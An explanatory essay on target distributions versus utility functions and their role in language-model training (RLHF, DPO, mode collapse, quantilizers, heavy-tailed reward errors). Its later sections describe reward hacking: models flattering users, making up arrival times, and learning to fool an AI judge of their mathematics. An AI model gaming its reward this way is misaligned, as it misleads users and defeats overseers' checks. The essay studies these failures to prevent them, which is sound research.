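A target distribution does provide such a distance, the KL divergence from the forecast. A utility function with a maximum also provides one, the shortfall of expected utility from that maximum, although its units are arbitrary. Neither measure necessarily shows how much work remains. In the grid world described earlier, where the target treated all the wrong squares alike, stopping next to the goal has the same divergence as stopping in the far corner. For the nearer square to count as progress, the designer has to include the grid's layout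 in the goal, using either a target distribution or a utility function.

Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". Economists typically calculate utility from a few simple features, such as the amounts of various goods someone consumes, and can do so for almost any state of the world. An architect planning a cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say whether a 40% chance of one cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another. Ngo compares the architect to a rocket that stays on course by correcting its errors, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. Correcting errors works best near the goal. A student who wants to run a large company first has to choose between very different plans, which is easier if they can compare the plans' chances of success.

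Target distributions and utility functions don't really differ in this way. A complete target distribution gives every outcome a number, so under the log-score rule it also determines an answer to the question about the two cathedrals. If the architect has no answer, they don't have a complete target distribution either. And a utility function can be deep, because it can depend on whether the vaults fit the columns.

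*On Goal-Models* also questions whether a model should be defined as a distribution over observations. Ngo compares this to defining a parliament as something that produces laws, which is true but leaves out the debates and bargains that produce them. A model of the world may similarly consist of many partial models that are sometimes inconsistent with each other. Ngo considers a type of network that allows inconsistency between its parts and then finds the single distribution with the least total inconsistency. The product of Alice's and Bob's targets is a simple case, with a remaining inconsistency of 0.84. Ngo is suspicious of such global measures and would prefer most inconsistencies to be resolved locally by the parts.

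One reply compared utility functions and goal-models to a word's extension, which is what it refers to, and its intension, which is how it picks that out. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but in different ways. Similarly, a program and a table of its outputs can give the same answers, but only the program contains the method. On this view, a utility function is like the table and a goal-model is like the program, and one can sometimes work out at least part of the utility function from the goal-model.

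The same commenter argued that agents need goal-models when their picture of the world changes. The courier that discovers parcel lockers has no entry for them in a table of outcomes. If its goal includes the reason for delivering parcels, that recipients should be able to use what they ordered, it can work out that leaving a parcel in a locker counts as delivery if the recipient can open it. But a programmer could write that reason into a utility function too. The commenter's point is a good argument against storing a goal as a bare table, whether of utilities or probabilities.

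Another reply pointed out that a model conditioned on success, like those Karwowski studied, can act on a goal without scoring anything. Such a model may not provide an estimate of its chance of success, and it can treat things that merely accompany success as causes of it.

A goal represented as a probability distribution can be conditioned. For example, conditioning a target distribution over whole cathedrals on the parts that already exist gives a distribution over the remaining parts, which an architect could sample to get new designs. A utility function can be used this way only after someone converts it into a distribution, which requires a temperature and often a great deal of computation. Probability also provides the measures of divergence and conflict used above, though their values depend on the temperature too.

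A robot can revise one part of a combined goal only if it has kept the parts separate. Suppose Bob learns that the cake contains nuts, which he can't eat, and no longer cares who gets it. If the robot has stored the two targets separately, it can replace Bob's with a uniform one and multiply again, which gives about (0.61, 0.10, 0.29), so Alice gets the cake. If it has stored only their product, (0.29, 0.29, 0.42), it can't work out Bob's contribution and remove it. The same is true of utility functions, where the robot would need to have stored Bob's and Alice's separately rather than only their sum.

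## Target distributions in language-model training

Language-model training also multiplies two goals, one to write as the model did before and one to earn a reward. Developers keep a copy of the earlier model, so they can divide its probabilities out of the product, leaving the factor for reward.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every complete reply. If we treat each reply as an outcome, the probabilities of the replies form the model's predicted distribution $q$, which training adjusts directly. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that most stages of training bring $q$ closer to some target distribution $p$.

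In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The target is the distribution of that text, and the loss is $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, the reversed divergence that gave bizarre results for the courier robot. It suits pre-training because developers have samples from the target and don't want the model to rule out anything that people write. In on-policy distillation, which several AI companies now use, a student model writes its own replies and the target is a teacher model's distribution. The student minimises $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is the matching rule. Huang and colleagues prove that random noise in the training signal vanishes when the student already matches the teacher. The noise can become arbitrarily worse than in ordinary imitation when the student often writes replies to which the teacher assigns very low probability.

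### Reward with a penalty for change

Neither of those stages needs a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the language model to earn a high reward $r$. They also penalise it for moving away from the base model $m$, which is the language model before this stage. With a positive constant $\tau$ that sets the size of the penalty, the aim is to maximise

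$$\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)-\tau D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Since $r(x)=\tau\log e^{r(x)/\tau}$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$-\tau\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}}$$

Dividing the denominator by its total $Z$ turns it into a distribution:

$$p(x)=\frac{m(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}}{Z}$$

The objective is then $\tau\log Z-\tau D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. Only the second term depends on $q$, so the objective is maximized when $q=p$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference. The target has the same form as in KL control, with the base model in place of the passive dynamics and $\tau$ as the temperature.

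Suppose the courier company has a model that answers customers whose parcels are late. Its reply can be an apology, the parcel's location, or the parcel's location and arrival time.

| Reply | Base model | Reward | Target, $\tau=1$ | Target, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.00000001 |
| Location | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| Location and arrival time | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.9999 |

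At a temperature of 1, the three weights are 0.6, $0.3e$ and $0.1e^2$, or about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.15, gives the target distribution. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and the divergence from the base model is 0.30. At a temperature of 0.1, the average reward is almost 2 and the divergence is 2.30.

### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reads this formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the strength of the evidence, and the target is the posterior. The prior odds are 6 to 1 in favour of the first reply, the bare apology, over the third. The evidence favours the third reply by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the posterior odds are about 1.2 to 1 in its favour.

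They argue that the divergence penalty is essential because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A story-writing model, for example, would always write the same highest-reward story. They also point out that minimising divergence from a target distribution works without reward maximisation, but that models become degenerate when trained only to maximise reward. They conclude that the divergence explains the method's success.

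The penalised objective uses the reward $r(x)-\tau\log(q(x)/m(x))$, which isn't a utility function over replies because it depends on $q(x)$, the probability that the model currently gives reply $x$.

The Bayesian reading has a practical advantage because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A developer who wants to ban curse words can set the target probability of any text containing one to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. They can then train a model towards this target, or keep the base model and discard any reply that contains a curse word. But "evidence" is a loose term here, because it doesn't come from any event the model could learn about, and the developer chooses the temperature, which sets how strong the evidence is. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance for choosing such settings.

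Conditioning on success made the courier overoptimistic about the road. A chat model avoids this problem when the reward depends only on the text, since the model controls every token. A model that also searches the web or runs programs gets results it doesn't control, so its developer has to hold the probabilities of those results fixed, as Levine's repair does.

### Reading the reward from the model

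Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reversed the translation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Solving the target formula for the reward gives

$$r(x)=\tau\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\tau\log Z$$

For the three replies at a temperature of 1, the logarithms of the ratios of target to base probability are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.77, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The logarithms of the target probabilities alone are −1.28, −0.97 and −1.07, which would rank the second reply highest. The third reply is 3.4 times as probable under the target as under the base model, but its base probability was so low that it is still less probable than the second. We therefore need the base model as a reference measure to read the goal from the trained model.

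The method uses this to skip the reward model. The usual model of people's choices says that they prefer reply $x$ to reply $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x)-r(y))$, where $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better reply 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Substituting the formula for the reward cancels $Z$, which is the same for both replies. If $q$ is the model in training, $x$ the reply that people preferred and $y$ the one they rejected, the loss for the pair is

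$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}-\tau\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}\right)$$

At the start, $q$ equals $m$, so the model gives each reply in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the ratio $q/m$ for preferred replies relative to rejected ones. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this is more stable and much simpler to implement than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that it performed as well as or better than existing methods, with almost no tuning.

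Comparisons determine only differences in reward between replies to the same question, so an unknown constant remains, as with any utility function. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, this model of choice also fixes the unit, because it ties the size of a difference to how consistently people choose. If every comparison favours the third reply over the second, the size can't be inferred, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between their ratios grows and no finite reward difference minimises it. The temperature then no longer keeps the model near its base.

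### Why trained models repeat themselves

Developers now train many models on problems with checkable answers, scoring a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. These models get better at answering on the first attempt, but their answers often become less varied. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. They used GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved many more problems than the base model, but by 16 attempts the base model had solved more. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

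Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of divergence. $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ only mildly penalises a model $q$ for giving little probability to some of the outputs that the target $p$ covers, so a model that can't match the target exactly will tend to keep a few correct proofs and drop the rest.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target instead. A flexible enough model should reach its target with either divergence, but the target itself often has a single peak. Its odds between two replies are

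$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)}=\frac{m(x)}{m(y)}\,e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 0.001, which is common in practice, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a reply more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as an alternative that was equally likely under the base model. If two replies have equal rewards, their odds stay as they were in the base model. For example, if the base model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 2% of the time, and both methods earn the same reward, algebra will still be 15 times as common as geometry at any temperature.

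The two groups partly disagree about what variety is. Kruszewski and colleagues hold that a model preserves the base model's variety if it keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers, while GX-Chen and colleagues consider a target varied only if it makes all good answers highly probable. Neither the reward nor the divergence determines which of these a developer should want.

In one experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, a model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2". With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually "1", which the base model also preferred. The target distribution doesn't fully explain this collapse. Because the rewards were equal, the target kept the base model's odds between the two answers, so a model that matched it would still have written "2" sometimes unless the base model almost never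 did.

Noise in training can explain the difference. Suppose a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, and training on a small random sample moves one of them to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. Its average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in either case. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy, entropy falls on average whenever a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, even if every answer earns the same reward. Their theorem predicts this even when every reward is −1, which penalises common answers most often and so might be expected to increase variety. In that case the expected fall comes from rare but large drops, which they observed when they tried it.

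*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. If we hold that divisor fixed during each update, training increases $\sum_x r(x)\log q(x)$, which is highest when the probabilities $q(x)$ are proportional to the rewards $r(x)$. For the customer-service model, the resulting probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

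*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves, on the contrary, that a penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives nonzero probability to everything the base model could do. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible. At a temperature of 0.1 in the table above, customers would see the bare apology about once in 80 million replies.

### Matching against maximising

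Several research teams have tested whether training towards an explicit target distribution does better than maximising reward. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming problems to match a target proportional to the exponential of the reward, and compared the results with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that limits the size of each update. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used puzzles such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. They computed a target from the rewards of each group of sampled solutions, and added a loss to GRPO that pulls the model's relative probabilities for those solutions towards the target.

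| Test | Matching | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, mathematics, 32 billion parameters | 48.4% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Same, 7 billion parameters | 35.6% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Same, programming (LiveCodeBench), 7 billion parameters | 37.4% | 32.8% | 35.1% |
| Li and colleagues, puzzles in text, solution quality | 43.9% | 40.1% | |
| Same, puzzles in images | 43.1% | 38.4% | |

The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, and matching didn't score highest on all of them. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school competition, the larger model scored 24.0% with matching and 26.9% with PPO. Another AI model judged the answers from matching to be nearly twice as varied as those from PPO. Li and colleagues also report gains of 2.0% on mathematics and 2.3% on unrelated tasks.

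It is less clear that matching caused the improvement in *FlowRL*. Its final target includes the base model as a factor, so it has the same form as the target of ordinary penalised training. As Li and colleagues point out, *FlowRL* also minimises the divergence in the same direction. To keep training stable, *FlowRL* divides log probabilities by the length of the answer. For answers of $n$ tokens, the loss is then zero when the model matches a target whose exponent on the reward is $n$ times as large as in the original formula. With answers of a thousand tokens, this target is very sharp and comes close to discarding wrong answers. A correction for slightly outdated samples mattered more than the choice of objective. Without the correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below both rivals.

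Kruszewski and colleagues isolated the effect of the divergence by varying it while keeping the target fixed as the base model with all wrong proofs removed. Their family of divergences has a setting $\alpha$, where values near 1 give the matching rule and values near 0 give the reversed divergence. At $\alpha = 0.999$, the model did about as well as GRPO on the first attempt. At 0.25, it did worse on the first attempt but solved more problems within 256 attempts than any other method they tested. No setting was best at every number of attempts. The choice of divergence therefore affects a real model, which can't reach its target exactly, though the evidence comes from one base model and 200 test problems.

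GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target instead. Their method picks the good answer with the highest probability under the base model, and raises the rewards of the other good answers by just enough to make them all equally probable in the target. At a temperature of 0.1, the geometric solution's reward would rise by $0.1\times\log 15$, or 0.27. In the experiment with "1" and "2", many runs then gave both answers almost equally often. On creative questions, this method scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the direction of the penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the larger gain is convincing. One of their measures of variety, based on meaning, didn't improve.

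A third approach keeps the reward but narrows the penalty. Huang and colleagues penalize the model only for changing the relative proportions of correct answers, not for moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones. In mathematics tests with a small model, this preserved variety about as well as an ordinary penalty but reached higher accuracy. Training with no penalty gave the best results on problems like those in the training set, but performance collapsed on much harder ones.

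### Whether a target restrains an agent

AI safety researchers worry that an agent will pursue a flawed goal too hard. Depending on the rule it follows, an agent with a target distribution may stop once it has matched the target, because it has nothing left to do.

A log-score agent still chooses the most probable outcome under the target distribution. With the customer-service target, it always gives the second reply at a temperature of 1 and the third at 0.1.

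An agent that matches a target distribution stops optimizing once it reaches the target, but it also reproduces the target's bad outcomes. At a temperature of 1, 28% of customers get an apology and no information. If the base model makes up an arrival time in one reply out of a thousand and the reward model doesn't detect the error, the trained model will keep making up arrival times at the same rate relative to honest replies with the same reward.

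Lowering the temperature removes bad replies that the reward model scores low, but makes those it mistakenly scores high more likely. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 10 to a reply made of absurd flattery, which the base model writes once in a million times. At a temperature of 1, the target gives flattery a probability of only 1%, because the reward multiplies its base probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, which is too small to offset its rarity. At 0.5, the factor is $e^{20}$ and the probability rises to 98%. A matching agent will rarely give such bad replies only as long as the reward model's errors, divided by the temperature, are small compared with the negative logarithm of the replies' probability under the base model.

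Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" sets a firmer limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with an agent told to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by their estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as probable as it was in the base distribution. Flattery with a base probability of one in a million can therefore reach at most one in 10,000, however high the reward model scores it. Generating 100 replies and keeping the highest-scoring one has the same limit.

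A quantilizer is a matching agent whose target is the top slice of the base distribution. The shape of that target limits how much more likely the quantilizer can make any action, whereas a log-score agent with the same target would just pick the most common action in the slice. The limit prevents harm only if harm is rare enough in the base distribution. If one base action in a thousand is a disaster, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% could cause one up to 10% of the time. Expected harm can likewise be up to 100 times higher than under the base distribution, so the design is safe only where ordinary behaviour has very low expected harm.

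### Rewards with extreme errors

In experiments with reward models, as a language model diverges from its base model, the true quality of its replies first rises and then falls, while the measured reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Penalising this divergence doesn't obviously help, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, at the same divergence, an explicit penalty yields more measured reward than stopping early but no more true reward.

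*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when a penalty on divergence from the base model can fail completely. The paper treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The paper proves that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policies earn arbitrarily high measured reward with almost no divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may be no better than the base model in true value.

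Suppose the probability of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$. There are many ways to raise the average reward by about 15 by making extreme replies more common:

| Rewards above | Share in base model | New share | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in $10^9$ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

As the replies become more extreme, the model has to give fewer of them and its penalty shrinks. If the probability of a reward above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 15 however extreme the replies were.

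For a heavy-tailed reward, the total $Z$ is infinite at every temperature, so there is no target distribution for the model to match. The same problem arose with endless paperclips, but here the rewards come from mistakes. Real replies have a maximum length, so their rewards are bounded and $Z$ is finite, but a few absurd replies can still make up most of it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering the temperature raises the true value without limit. Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors also lead to different results when an agent picks at random from replies above a reward threshold, as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to its starting level.

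Rewards from two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed when tested. The best token sequence found in a search for unusually high rewards would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 if used in 1% of replies, at a divergence of 13.35. This is evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, but other reward models could have heavier tails, and errors probably aren't independent of true value. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule out this kind of failure by capping the reward.

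Another solution is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outcomes whose probability has risen by a large factor. The version in the table, the logarithm of the average of $q(x)/m(x)$ under $q$, penalizes the more extreme trick more. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting this kind of divergence also limits the average reward, for a class of heavy tails that shrink faster than those in the table. In their experiments, measured and true reward agreed better with a Rényi penalty than with a KL penalty.

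All of these penalties keep the model close to its base, on the assumption that the reward model is more reliable there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the objective. It derives a link between this flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and confirms the correlation experimentally. The method did better than a KL penalty in several settings, including one where models otherwise learned to fool an AI judge of their mathematics. Distance from the base model is therefore only a rough guide to where a reward can be trusted, and a target distribution built from that distance has the same weakness.
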